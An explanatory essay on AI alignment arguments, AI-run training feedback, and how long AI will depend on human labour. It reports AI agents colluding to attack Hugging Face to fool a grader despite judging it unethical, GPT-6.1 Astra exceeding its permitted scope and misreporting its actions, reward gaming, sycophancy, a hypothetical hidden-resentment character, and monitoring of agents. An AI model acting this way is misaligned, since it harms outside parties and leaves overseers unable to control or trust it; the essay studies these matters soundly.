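Both claims can be true. A child could in principle grow up speaking any language, but one raised in Lisbon will almost certainly speak Portuguese. The Cosmos Institute accepts the thesis in the abstract and objects only to using it to make predictions about language models.

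That seems right, but the thesis still rules out some comforting inferences. If a model gets much better at medicine, that isn't evidence that it cares more about patients. And if a capable system with terrible goals is possible, somebody might build one on purpose. The essay acknowledges that surprisingly little extra training can remove what post-training added. But the thesis doesn't imply that a trained system's goals are a random draw from all possible goals, and it doesn't estimate how often training goes wrong.

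The essay also makes a bolder claim, that a language model may be unable to master human norms while remaining indifferent to them. Its argument is that words get their meaning from how people use them, so a model can't learn the words without learning the norms. This works for simple norms, such as the difference between a threat and a request, but is much less convincing for fairness or honesty. A blackmailer has to know exactly how a threat differs from a request, but knowing this doesn't make him treat people better. The essay suggests that simple and demanding norms may lie on one continuum, but it offers little evidence that learning the simple ones brings commitment to the demanding ones.

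The lack of any catastrophe in real-world use, which the essay cites, is also weak evidence that AI systems have good values. Systems unable to cause a catastrophe would have the same record whatever their values were.

### The comparison with evolution

While orthogonality concerns possible minds, the comparison with evolution starts from something that already happened. Natural selection favoured people who had more surviving children, yet the people it produced use contraception. They want sex and companionship, which used to lead to children fairly reliably, and many were glad to have them without children once they could. Training might likewise give an AI system wants that lead to good conduct only under training conditions. From people's point of view, nothing went wrong with contraception, but with AI they would be in evolution's position, because the system they had trained could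 follow its own wants instead of behaving as they intended.

The comparison between training and natural selection fits some parts of training better than others. When developers train a model on example answers, they can show it the conduct they want, notice a result they dislike and train again before release. Natural selection can do none of this. But when a program rewards a model for passing tests, the training favours whatever behaviour passes, much as natural selection favoured whatever traits led to more descendants. The comparison therefore gives more reason to worry about training on rewarded tasks than about imitation, and a forecast based on it depends on how much of future training consists of rewarded tasks.

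### Would a human-like character survive further training?

Bostock (2026), in *I’m Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, assumes for the sake of argument that post-training selects a human-like character, and agrees that the method seems to work today. Bostock is worried about superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.

Newer models reason at length before they answer. In Bostock's simplified picture, they suggest several answers and then choose one, and the character can influence both steps. Suppose a robot is fetching coffee and a baby is in the way. A friendly character wouldn't suggest kicking the baby aside, or would reject the idea after considering what would happen to the baby. Reward-driven training makes both steps better at getting the coffee, or at whatever else developers score.

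If developers keep developing the system until it is superintelligent, it will face choices that nobody has written about. Bostock illustrates this with nonsense words, asking what a virtuous Claude would think about "plorking humanity's greenge". A person who became vastly more intelligent would also have to extend old values to new cases, but they would do so through a human way of learning, while the model would do so through whatever its training had reinforced. Bostock compares that training to growing up doing maths and programming problems while receiving heroin and electric shocks. Bostock expects the model to extend its values differently than a person would, and thinks the difference would be fatal.

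One of several readers who replied to the post pointed out that Bostock compares a specific training method with an unspecified ideal way for people to become wiser. Real methods of boosting human intelligence might damage values too. This criticism is fair, but it makes the human route look worse without making the AI route any safer.

Another reader expected much more continuity. The motives that developers had reinforced all along would mostly persist, because the model would never suddenly notice that it was superintelligent and have to guess afresh how to behave. This reader worried instead that training might select a character who resents its position but hides it, since human text is also full of slave revolts, rebellious machines and people who hate dull work. Such a character might stop hiding its resentment once it no longer had to care what people think. The change would look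 sudden, but the system would have been misaligned from the start and would have behaved well only because it was weak.

The two sides also disagree about how reward-driven training changes a model's character. Suppose a model already reasons about as well as the best human writers, and training rewards its luckiest attempts, which are slightly better. The parts of the model that predict ordinary human thinking might contribute less to those attempts, in which case training would gradually weaken them. But the same rewards might strengthen traits that people would recognise, such as patience and concentration. Developers can also alternate rewarded tasks with character training to counter any drift away from human thinking.

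A third reply is that people don't have to shape a superintelligence directly. Developers could aim to build trustworthy AI researchers with roughly human ability and let those AIs shape the superintelligence. The training text contains plenty of examples for AIs at that level to follow, so this is more promising than guessing what a virtuous superintelligence would do. But people must be able to tell whether the AI researchers are trustworthy, and to check work that people may not have the time or skill to do themselves.

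Bostock gives good reasons to expect some drift, but whether that drift would be fatal depends on how large it is and whether developers can correct it. These are empirical questions, and two events in 2026 bear on them, though they involved systems well short of superintelligence.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its AI agents (systems that carry out computer tasks on their own) could exploit security flaws. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to communicate. They exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates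 AI systems, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, another research group.

The trouble usually began when agents were accidentally given impossible tasks. They looked for ways to cheat, and within hours the group could produce the right answers without doing the work. But the agents expected an automated grader to check how they got the answers, although as far as the investigators could tell, OpenAI hadn't set up that check. Hundreds of agents worked on ways to fool the grader, and the investigators concluded that the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn how it worked.

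The investigators had about 1,300 records of what individual agents did, including their written reasoning. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents realised that the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined anyway because they expected it to help the group cheat, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Of 533 agents already using the message board, over 90 per cent quickly took part. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably make them fail their own tasks but would give the others useful information. Others acted as recruiters and pressured agents that had little budget left.

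This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model can't learn human norms without coming to care about them. The agents could apply the norm well enough to call the attack unethical, but they went ahead anyway. A year earlier, METR (2025) had also reported that models in simpler tests knew that cheating went against users' intentions and cheated anyway.

The intrusion does fit the concession that models inherit all our traits, good and bad. Loyalty and self-sacrifice, which people admire in other settings, are familiar human behaviour, and so is peer pressure. Here the agents were loyal to one another and not to the people whose servers they were attacking. An AI system can therefore have very human values without being aligned.

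Nothing in these findings suggests that the agents wanted to harm anyone or had a long-term plan of their own. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title, reported that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. At least 7 per cent of the records contained false entries that agents had created deliberately, but those the investigators saw were small, obvious tests of a trick meant for the grader. The exercise had also told the agents to break into software, so an attack was closer to their assigned work than it would be for an agent booking flights.

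The escalation from the incidents of six months before still alarmed Cotra. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes her as writing that this incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". An agent that will help hundreds of others attack a company for the sake of a test score is dangerous even if it hates no one.

OpenAI stated in its technical report that the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that it hadn't intended to release. Greenblatt estimated that GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, accounted for roughly 5 per cent of the activity. The prototype was unusually persistent, so its conduct is a poor guide to how often a typical chatbot misbehaves, but better evidence of what current training can produce when developers push for persistence.

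The investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose in training. OpenAI says the behaviour emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier, and that alignment failed as much as security did, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. That would fit the earlier experiments in which a model learned a narrow bad habit and then misbehaved more widely, but nobody outside OpenAI has established that this happened.

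The findings about motives are also tentative because the investigators had only six days on site and couldn't question the prototype. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models under investigation, to read the records. They didn't notice it lying, but they weren't confident they would have caught it. This complicates the plan to let trustworthy AI researchers solve the harder problems, since people already struggle to check this kind of work.

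The Decoder reported that METR has documented dozens more such incidents across all the major AI companies, not just OpenAI. METR wants independent researchers to trace the motives in serious cases back to training.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI's next models show how quickly alignment can change between versions. In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September 2026, OpenAI claimed that the model was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, and stronger at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. It listed improvements ranging from the pretraining data to the grading of rewarded tasks. But in simulations by the UK's AI Security Institute, GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out unauthorised attacks, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Both findings could be true,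 because a model can improve on most tests and still get worse on an important one.

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but confirmed on 28 September that it would not, according to Ray's (2026) *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. The new version had performed worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. It sometimes carried on with a project without asking permission, used outside tools when that was unsafe, or gave a false account of what it had done.

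It was also better at finishing difficult work. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told *The Wall Street Journal* that the model had improved on "model laziness", the tendency to stop before a task is complete. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* reports her view that it is hard to make an agent push through obstacles and still stay within its permitted scope. This is plausible, because an obstacle may be a technical problem or a restriction somebody set on purpose, and training that rewards an agent for getting past the first kind may also teach it to get past the second.

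The Cosmos Institute predicts that models should gain some alignment without extra work as they learn a richer picture of human norms. GPT-6.1 Astra could do more than its predecessor but was less reliable about limits, which counts against any simple claim that alignment grows with capability. Richer pretraining may have helped, and later training may have more than cancelled out the benefit. OpenAI says it will investigate the cause. Until it publishes an answer, we can't tell from this case which stage of training was responsible.

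### Whose values?

Even a perfect method for passing on human values wouldn't settle whose values to pass on. A user who gives an agent a job wants it finished. OpenAI wants satisfied users, but it also wants to avoid another incident like the one at Hugging Face. The owner of a server that the agent comes across would like it left alone, but isn't part of the conversation and has never rated an answer. An agent's laziness mostly affects the user, while an agent that exceeds its permitted scope can easily cause problems for strangers.

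This also shows why it is incomplete to say that models inherit all of us. Nearly everyone's views may appear somewhere in the training text, but post-training selects among them, and in the experiments by Liu and colleagues it usually overrepresented the larger group's opinions. A model can therefore know a minority's views well while its behavior almost never reflects them.

More intelligence might not settle the disagreement. Bostock expects that people's values would only partly converge, even if people became much wiser by methods they approved of. Bostock also distrusts anyone who claims to have a simple definition of the good, because such definitions tend to leave out much of what other people care about. If Bostock is right, there is no single set of human values for an AI to discover, so somebody has to choose which values it should have.

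Sometimes the choice is openly political. Bostock mentions that Claude is uncomfortable with the use of Anthropic's models to help the Pentagon capture Nicolás Maduro. Some people would want an AI to refuse such work, and others would be outraged if it did. Training on more human text can't resolve this disagreement, because the text contains both opinions.

But people who disagree about Maduro can still agree that an AI agent should report truthfully what it has done, ask before it exceeds its task and keep out of other people's computers. People expect roughly the same of a neighbour. OpenAI's agents and GPT-6.1 Astra fell short of these expectations, so disagreement over whose values to teach can't explain those failures.

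## Do AI systems still need human feedback?

When a model misbehaves, as GPT-6.1 Astra did, its developer can change the training, but someone has to judge whether the new answers are better. People used to do most of the judging. They also wrote the text that models learn from and the expert answers that models imitate, checked finished work for mistakes, and decided which experiment to run next. As of late 2026, machines do some of each job. They have taken over the most work in tasks where a computer can check the result, and the least in deciding what counts as a good result.

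### New text and model collapse

Language models can write far more text than people can, but training new models on that text instead of human writing can make them worse. In *AI Models Collapse When Trained on Recursively Generated Data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues trained a small model on Wikipedia articles, had it write replacement text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the process. By the ninth round, the model continued a passage about medieval church architecture with a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

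They called this model collapse, and it starts with whatever is rare. Suppose a dialect word appears in 1 of every 1,000 sentences, and each model learns from 1,000 sentences written by the model before it (the numbers are invented). The chance that none of those sentences contains the word is

$(1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.37$

A model can't pass on a word that is missing from its training data, so once the word has gone it doesn't come back. Unusual opinions and minority customs can disappear in the same way.

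Shumailov and colleagues had already found that the decline was much milder when they kept a tenth of the original text. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, kept all of it and added each round's machine-written text to the pile. This is closer to what developers do, since nobody deletes Wikipedia after training on it. For a simple statistical model (linear regression), they could calculate the error $E_n$ after $n$ rounds. If each round's data replaces the last, the error grows without limit:

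$E_n = n E_1$

If the old data stays, the error levels off:

$E_n = E_1\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{9} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{n^2}\right) < 1.65\, E_1$

After ten rounds, replacing the old data each time gives ten times the original error, while keeping all of it gives about 1.55 times. By then, only a tenth of the accumulated data comes from humans.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues reached a less reassuring result in *Strong Model Collapse* (2025). They showed mathematically, also for regression, that even one machine-made example in a thousand can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. Both findings can be true, because a model can stop improving without getting worse. Members of the same group showed in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2025) that a checker can prevent the damage by discarding bad machine-made examples, even if the checker makes mistakes.

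More recent evidence also suggests that models can learn from their own output if something outside them sets the standard. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had AI agents design ways to make small models behave better. About 74 per cent of the agents' methods used text written by the model being trained, and the best methods also improved the models' scores on tests the agents had never seen. But each method had only about half an hour of training, so the results are weak evidence about what models would lose over many generations.

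Developers therefore still need human text, but much of it can be old text they already have. If people stopped publishing, developers could still train new models on that text, but the models would fall behind on laws, slang and events.

### Ratings and expert answers

Companies began replacing human raters with AI early on. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic showed a model two answers and a written principle, and asked which answer followed the principle better. They used the model's judgments instead of human ones to train a chatbot to be less harmful, although people still rated how helpful it was.

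Meta used over 1.4 million human comparisons to train its Llama 2-Chat model in 2023. Chen and colleagues got a surprisingly good result with about 2,400 training examples. They gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of a slightly more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and told Sonnet to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour by writing training data. Sonnet tested more than 50 solutions in around 60 hours. The best one drew its examples from simple templates and public datasets and raised the early version's score on an automated safety audit to 65 per cent. The released Opus 4.8, which had been through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 per cent.

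This doesn't show that 2,400 examples can replace a million ratings, because the early version of Opus had already received some alignment training, the audit covered only those ten kinds of misbehaviour, and nobody checked whether the improvement would last through further training on rewarded tasks. Sonnet had presumably also learned what counts as flattery or deception partly from people. People may no longer need to repeat the same judgement a million times, but an AI rater still relies on judgements they made earlier.

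The need for expert answers depends on whether a program can check the result. A program can confirm that an answer equals 42, but it can't easily confirm that an explanation would make sense to a worried patient. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in 2025 that its model R1-Zero had learned to solve competition maths problems through automatic scoring alone, with no example answers after pretraining. Its score on one American contest rose from about 16 to 71 per cent. But its answers mixed languages and were hard to read, so DeepSeek used thousands of example answers to start training the model it meant people to use.

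### Checking finished work

Programs already mark many of the maths and coding exercises in training. AI systems increasingly check less predictable work too, and people see only a little of it. At any time in August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. An automatic monitor examined every action before it ran and blocked about one decision in 47,000. A second system checked the agents' past activity and flagged roughly 100,000 records a week for more automated review. People received about 50 of the most serious cases.

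These checks exist to catch dangerous actions, and most never become training data, but they still show how much people have to review. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude writes more code. This makes reviewers valuable for now, but it also gives the company a reason to automate their work.

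### Choosing what to research

Somebody also has to decide which problems to work on. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI research and development Claude performs. It uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from level 0 (AI isn't involved) to level 5 (AI works with no human in the loop). At level 4, "leads", Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26 per cent of its work at this level in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Claude collaborated on or led more than 90 per cent of the work but had not reached level 5 in any area.

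Anthropic used Slack messages and other internal records to estimate how much of its AI R&D work Claude leads. There is no standard method for doing this, and the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work, as Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* notes. The figure also doesn't measure Claude's share of the important decisions, since Claude could lead hundreds of routine tasks in a project whose direction was set by two people.

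An outside assessment supports the general picture but not the exact figure. METR staff examined Anthropic's data and interviewed its researchers over 11 weeks. They found that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025, and estimated that AI was responsible for around 80 per cent of the acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Both numbers are very uncertain. Researchers told METR that AI mostly worked as their assistant. In informal polls, they estimated that the latest model made them up to 12 times as fast, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of this. According to Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish,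 quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), METR concluded that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own.

Two experiments with the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, help explain what is missing. In the main experiment by Chen and colleagues, five agents worked in parallel on one kind of misbehaviour at a time, such as deception. Each agent read about earlier work, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model and received a score on three to five tests. For each test, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

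$\text{share} = \dfrac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}$

A model that went from 40 to 70 per cent honest answers would score 0.5. The researchers combined the test scores with a geometric mean, so a method that left even one score unimproved got zero overall.

The agents' best methods beat the best ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven problems the researchers tackled, and took an average of 6.4 hours to do so. The comparison favored the agents, because the researchers had up to eight hours to submit an idea and couldn't revise it, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. But starting from a human idea didn't improve the agents' results. The agents cost about $4 an hour, and the researchers cost $150.

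In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Opus 4.8 problems that came without a score. They gave an agent the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 worth of model use for each. Then they asked people who had written the original papers to grade the results. These graders rejected both, with marks of 2 and 1 out of 6.

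The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, although most of the colleagues surveyed beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors. But they showed poor judgement. They gave up on promising ideas after testing them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after 5. AI reviewers raised many of the objections that the human authors later made, but the agents responded by adding caveats to their papers instead of starting again, as they needed to.

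Two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the answers. Another run with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in much the same ways, but developers have since released stronger models, which may do better. The experiments are still informative because Opus did well when people had already turned a vague goal, such as making a model less deceptive, into a number, but badly when it had to decide for itself what would count as a good answer.

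### The developer's need and the model's need

If every rater, expert and researcher at a company went on strike, its next model would be worse, but its current one would still run. Someone who has downloaded a Llama model can use it for years without sending Meta any ratings.

The developer therefore needs human feedback. A finished model would need it too only if it kept learning while in use, or if it reliably favoured something that only a better successor could bring about. Being trained by people does not by itself mean that a model meets either condition.

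This limits what people can gain by withholding feedback. A strike might persuade the company to pay raters better or change its plans, but it wouldn't make the current model kinder. Human raters are also losing leverage over the company, because it can get judgements from AI raters too.

### Learning to please the raters

When feedback does reach a model through training, it may teach the wrong lesson. People tend to like answers that agree with them, and training can turn a mild preference into a strong habit. Suppose raters choose the agreeable answer 60 per cent of the time, odds of 1.5 to 1, and a model starts out agreeing half the time. Under the reward formulas described earlier, training with $\beta = 1$ makes the model agree 60 per cent of the time. With $\beta = 5$ the odds become

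$1.5^5 \approx 7.6$

and the model agrees about 88 per cent of the time, although the raters' tastes haven't changed.

Researchers call this tendency to tell users what they want to hear "sycophancy." In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the chatbot had become overly flattering. The company later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and that it thought its changes had weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

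Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, found that sycophancy has a more complicated history than human feedback alone would explain, so replacing the raters might not cure it. They tested 741 saved versions of 30 open models, from early pretraining to release. Each test described something a person had done and included a verdict of "wrong" or "acceptable", which the researchers had written but presented as the model's own earlier answer. The user then disagreed or made a neutral remark, and the model gave a second verdict. The researchers measured how much more often the model changed its verdict after disagreement than after the neutral remark.

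Most of the models already gave in to pressure before post-training began. In OLMo-3 7B, the difference rose from 0.24 to 0.59 late in pretraining, soon after its developers added text containing instructions. Across the models, post-training typically changed the difference by only about 0.11, raising it in some and lowering it in others.

Post-training had much more influence over which questions a model gave in on. Two companies had built chatbots on the same pretrained Llama model. Both chatbots judged a story in which the narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly nut allergy. When the user disagreed, one chatbot's chance of changing its verdict rose from 12 to 94 per cent, while the other's rose only from 49 to 60. An inspector who had tested only the second chatbot would have had little warning of how much a user's disagreement could sway the first.

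After pretraining, five versions of OLMo-3 learned only from rewards, without example answers or comparisons. The pretrained model predicted where these versions would give in much more accurately than it did for models trained through the usual stages. Removing human raters may therefore leave a model with whatever habits it picked up from its pretraining text.

The study has limits. A changed verdict could be a correction, because the researchers planted both right and wrong verdicts. The tests were in English and allowed only two answers, and the models differed in too many ways for the researchers to isolate a cause. The instructions added late in pretraining may have included chatbot answers that earlier raters had influenced.

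### Which feedback still influences values?

Feedback influences a model's values if it favours one way of treating people over another and developers then train on it. Developers also need accountants' corrections to improve the model's tax advice, software tests to improve its code, and new articles to keep its knowledge up to date, but these don't favour any particular way of treating people. Training on such material can still change the model's conduct by accident, as in the experiments with insecure code, but this doesn't give anyone control over how it behaves.

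Comparing two answers gives people more influence when the answers show different behavior and the rater can see the difference, as with the shop's chatbot and its private instructions. Users who click thumbs-up also continue to influence the model, but they may be rewarding it for pleasing them.

People have the most lasting influence when they write the principles, decide what counts as misbehaviour and choose the tests. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, one AI could train another, but people had listed the ten faults to fix. If a new model had an eleventh, the agents would not have tried to fix it. The researchers recognise this problem and suggest training an AI to predict new faults. People would then have to judge its predictions, which is harder than choosing the better of two answers.

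Those decisions take far fewer people than rating did. A few hundred employees could set the standards for a model with hundreds of millions of users, most of whom would have no say. Those employees can influence the model's values only while they train it. After that, they can still change its instructions or switch it off.

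## How long will AI need people to keep its machines running?

A finished model can run for years without another rating, but it stops if the power is cut off. Supplying its power and chips takes many stages of physical work, starting in mines, some of which supply the very pure quartz that chipmaking needs. Companies refine silicon, grow it into crystals and slice the crystals into wafers. In a chip factory, lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns on each wafer, and other machines etch the patterns and add layers of metal. Builders put up a data centre for the finished chips and connect it to the grid. Because chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat, the building also needs pumps and fans to carry the heat away.

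If everyone who works on this chain stayed at home tomorrow, it would fail in stages. A data centre could overheat within minutes of losing its cooling. Power stations might run for hours or weeks, depending on their fuel and when something jammed. The chips could last for years, but there would be hardly any replacements. So AI needs electricians and mechanics almost continuously but could go much longer without miners.

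It is hard to say how many people all this takes. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 debate in the magazine *Asterisk*, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face attack, guessed that it takes tens of millions of people to sustain today's AI population. She said she didn't know the figure, and wanted someone to map the whole chain and track the number over time. The other debater, Timothy B. Lee, who runs the newsletter *Understanding AI*, didn't dispute her guess. A map would also have to settle who counts, since a copper miner in Chile supplies both data centres and kettle makers, and relies on other people to produce his food.

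The evidence on individual stages is patchy. Lee thinks that machines already do most of the routine work in chip factories and that people stay mainly to fix the machines. People still have to go to the site to climb poles, fell trees and thread cables through crawl spaces. Assembly takes relatively few people. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimate that factories able to make 10 million humanoid robots a year would take about 40,000 people to build and 40,000 to 120,000 to run. But those figures exclude everyone who makes the motors, mines the metal or generates the power, and most of Cotra's tens of millions are probably in jobs like these.

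### Robots at the end of 2026

Much of the remaining work suits human bodies, so both sides of the debate watch humanoid robots. Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025. Manufacturers shipped over 22,000 in the first half of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research figures in The Standard's *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot* (2026). They shipped at least 16,000 more in the third quarter, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026).

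Few of these robots do anything that AI depends on. In the first half of the year, according to Counterpoint's figures in *Se triplicaron los envíos de robots humanoides en un año* (2026), 33.6 per cent went into entertainment, 27 per cent into research and producing data, 19 per cent into guiding people around public places, 12.8 per cent into manufacturing and 4.9 per cent into logistics. WAM's *China humanoid makers hold 97% of global shipments, report says* (2026) reports a rival research firm's claim that more than 70 per cent of shipments went to industrial and commercial uses. The two counts may not conflict, because Counterpoint's figures also add up to about 70 per cent if "commercial" includes entertainment and guided tours.

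The few robots in factories have become much more dependable. In March 2026 a Xiaomi robot that supplied nuts to a car production line succeeded 90.2 per cent of the time. By July the company claimed 98 per cent, against about 99 per cent for people. Chip.pl's *Robot awansował z praktykanta. Tylko jeden punkt dzieli robota Xiaomi od człowieka* (2026) works out that the robot would still fail nearly eight times in an eight-hour shift, about twice as often as a person. Xiaomi's figures don't show how often someone had to step in or service the robot.

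Robots are further behind on speed and working hours. At a Chinese bearing factory, about a dozen humanoids each take 35 to 40 seconds to load a part that a skilled worker loads in 15. City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In* reports that in a year they ran for around 1,000 hours and completed over 60,000 parts. That is about one part a minute, so the hours are probably a total for all the robots. If so, together they worked roughly half as many hours as one full-time employee.

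The best robot hands now match or surpass human hands for dexterity but not for sensitivity, according to Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming*. They can't find a single grain of sand by touch, as a person can. Robots also need the skill to use their hands. In 2025 the roboticist Benjie Holson set 15 household challenges, such as making a peanut butter sandwich and peeling an orange. Within four months the startup Physical Intelligence had demonstrated ten of them, but its robot succeeded only 52 per cent of the time and usually took four to ten times as long as a person, according to Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up to human workers any time soon* (2026).

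Tesla began making its Optimus robot on a production line in October 2026. Elon Musk wants to build 20,000 a week by the end of 2027, or about a million a year, according to ETV Bharat's *Tesla Starts Optimus Robot Production* (2026). But Tesla has repeatedly postponed deliveries to outside customers and now expects them in late 2027. Musk explained it would make no sense to sell a robot that breaks after a few weeks, according to Playtech's *Elon Musk recunoaște că robotul Tesla Optimus are încă probleme serioase* (2026).

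### When would AI no longer need people?

In January 2026 Cotra proposed a test for AI self-sufficiency that doesn't depend on what the robots look like. AI is self-sufficient if the AI systems could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely after every human suddenly died, using the chips, power plants, factories and robots they already had.

The test covers what exists in the world as well as what AI can do. An AI might know how to run a power station, but if human crews still operate all of them, it could lose its electricity before it had built the robots to take over. Copying also gets harder with time. At first the systems could fit more copies onto the same chips by making their code more efficient, but eventually they would need new chips, buildings and sources of power.

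A later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, describes three milestones on the way there, each for one sector of the economy at a time. Let $Q(H,A)$ be what a sector produces with both people and AI, $Q(0,A)$ what it would produce without people, and $Q(H,0)$ what it would produce without AI.

- Adequacy: $Q(0,A) > 0$. Some output continues without people, however little.
- Parity: $Q(0,A) > Q(H,0)$. Losing the AI would hurt output more than losing the people.
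- Supremacy: $Q(0,A) > Q(H,A)$. Output would rise if the people left.

A machine can be enormously useful without being adequate. Cotra expects that harvests would fall by well over 90 per cent if farmers gave up their tractors and other machinery, and by 100 per cent if the machinery stayed but the farmers disappeared. She thinks the same has been true of every major sector so far. In chess, by contrast, a human partner now adds nothing to a computer's play.

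A single chip factory might pass through the milestones like this, with invented figures for wafers per month:

| | People and AI | AI alone | People alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 10,000 | 0 | 8,000 |
| Adequacy | 12,000 | 200 | 8,000 |
| Parity | 15,000 | 9,000 | 8,000 |
| Supremacy | 20,000 | 21,000 | 8,000 |

Before adequacy, a chip factory's machines run until there is a jam that only a technician can clear. At adequacy, robots can clear it, but slowly and after ruining many wafers. By parity, the factory could lose its whole staff and still produce more than the staff could without AI. At supremacy, people only slow the factory down, perhaps because robots have to wait for someone to approve a repair.

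An adequate chip factory wouldn't by itself make AI self-sufficient. The factory's suppliers of wafers, gases, spare parts and electricity would have to work without people too. The factory would also have to replace chips as they wear out. Suppose the AI population runs on a million chips that last five years on average, and each wafer yields 60. At 200 wafers a month, the factory makes 144,000 chips a year, while 200,000 fail. The stock would shrink to about 720,000 chips and then hold steady. The AI population could survive on that many chips, but Cotra's test requires that it be able to keep growing.

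### Ten years or fifty

Cotra thinks AI is more likely than not to be self-sufficient within ten years. Lee puts the chance of that happening within twenty years at less than 10 per cent. His median estimate is fifty years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Lee's doubts come from reporting on delivery robots and self-driving cars. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where wheeled robots made by a company called Starship were delivering lunch, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a lot, but its robots still aren't everywhere, even though they needed no great breakthrough. This is decent evidence that working machines spread slowly. But delivering lunch earns small margins, and AI companies have far more to gain from extra chips than a restaurant does from cheaper delivery.

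The two also disagree about what limits today's robots. Cotra suspects the main limit is their software, not their bodies. Remote control can partly test this, because if a person can do a job by steering a robot from another room, the body is good enough and the software is the problem. Tesla's robots served drinks at a 2024 event, apparently with hidden human operators, so Cotra seems to be right about bartending. The event doesn't show whether the same body would last a year in a mine.

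Even if the software became good enough, manufacturers would still have to build the robots. Denain and Rivière imagine that demand for robots surges at the end of 2027. The main bottleneck is precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor lift a heavy limb. Current supplies are enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, but they think manufacturers could clearly make 1.5 to 3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. At 5 million a year, manufacturers would add 25 million robots over the next five years, which is within the range of Cotra's guess about the human workforce. Production alone doesn't rule out her forecast, but the robots would have to become useful by about 2030 and not wear out quickly.

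Lee doubts that they will last. Suppose 10 million robots each need four hours of repair a week. That would take a million human technicians working 40 hours a week, but only 250,000 robots, or 2.5 per cent of the fleet, if they could work 160 hours a week. Breakdowns therefore matter much less once robots can repair robots. But repair is fiddly work in awkward places, which robots do badly. It would also wear out their hands, which Tesla's engineers find among the hardest parts to make.

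A company won't buy a robot that costs more to maintain than a worker costs to employ. If there were no human workers left, AI systems could still use such robots, but only if someone had already built enough of them.

Lee also worries about tacit knowledge, which people have but haven't written down. He thinks that if every employee in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which setting stops a particular machine from causing a particular fault. Cotra replies that companies will train AI on this knowledge because doing so is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could work out the rest by trial and error.

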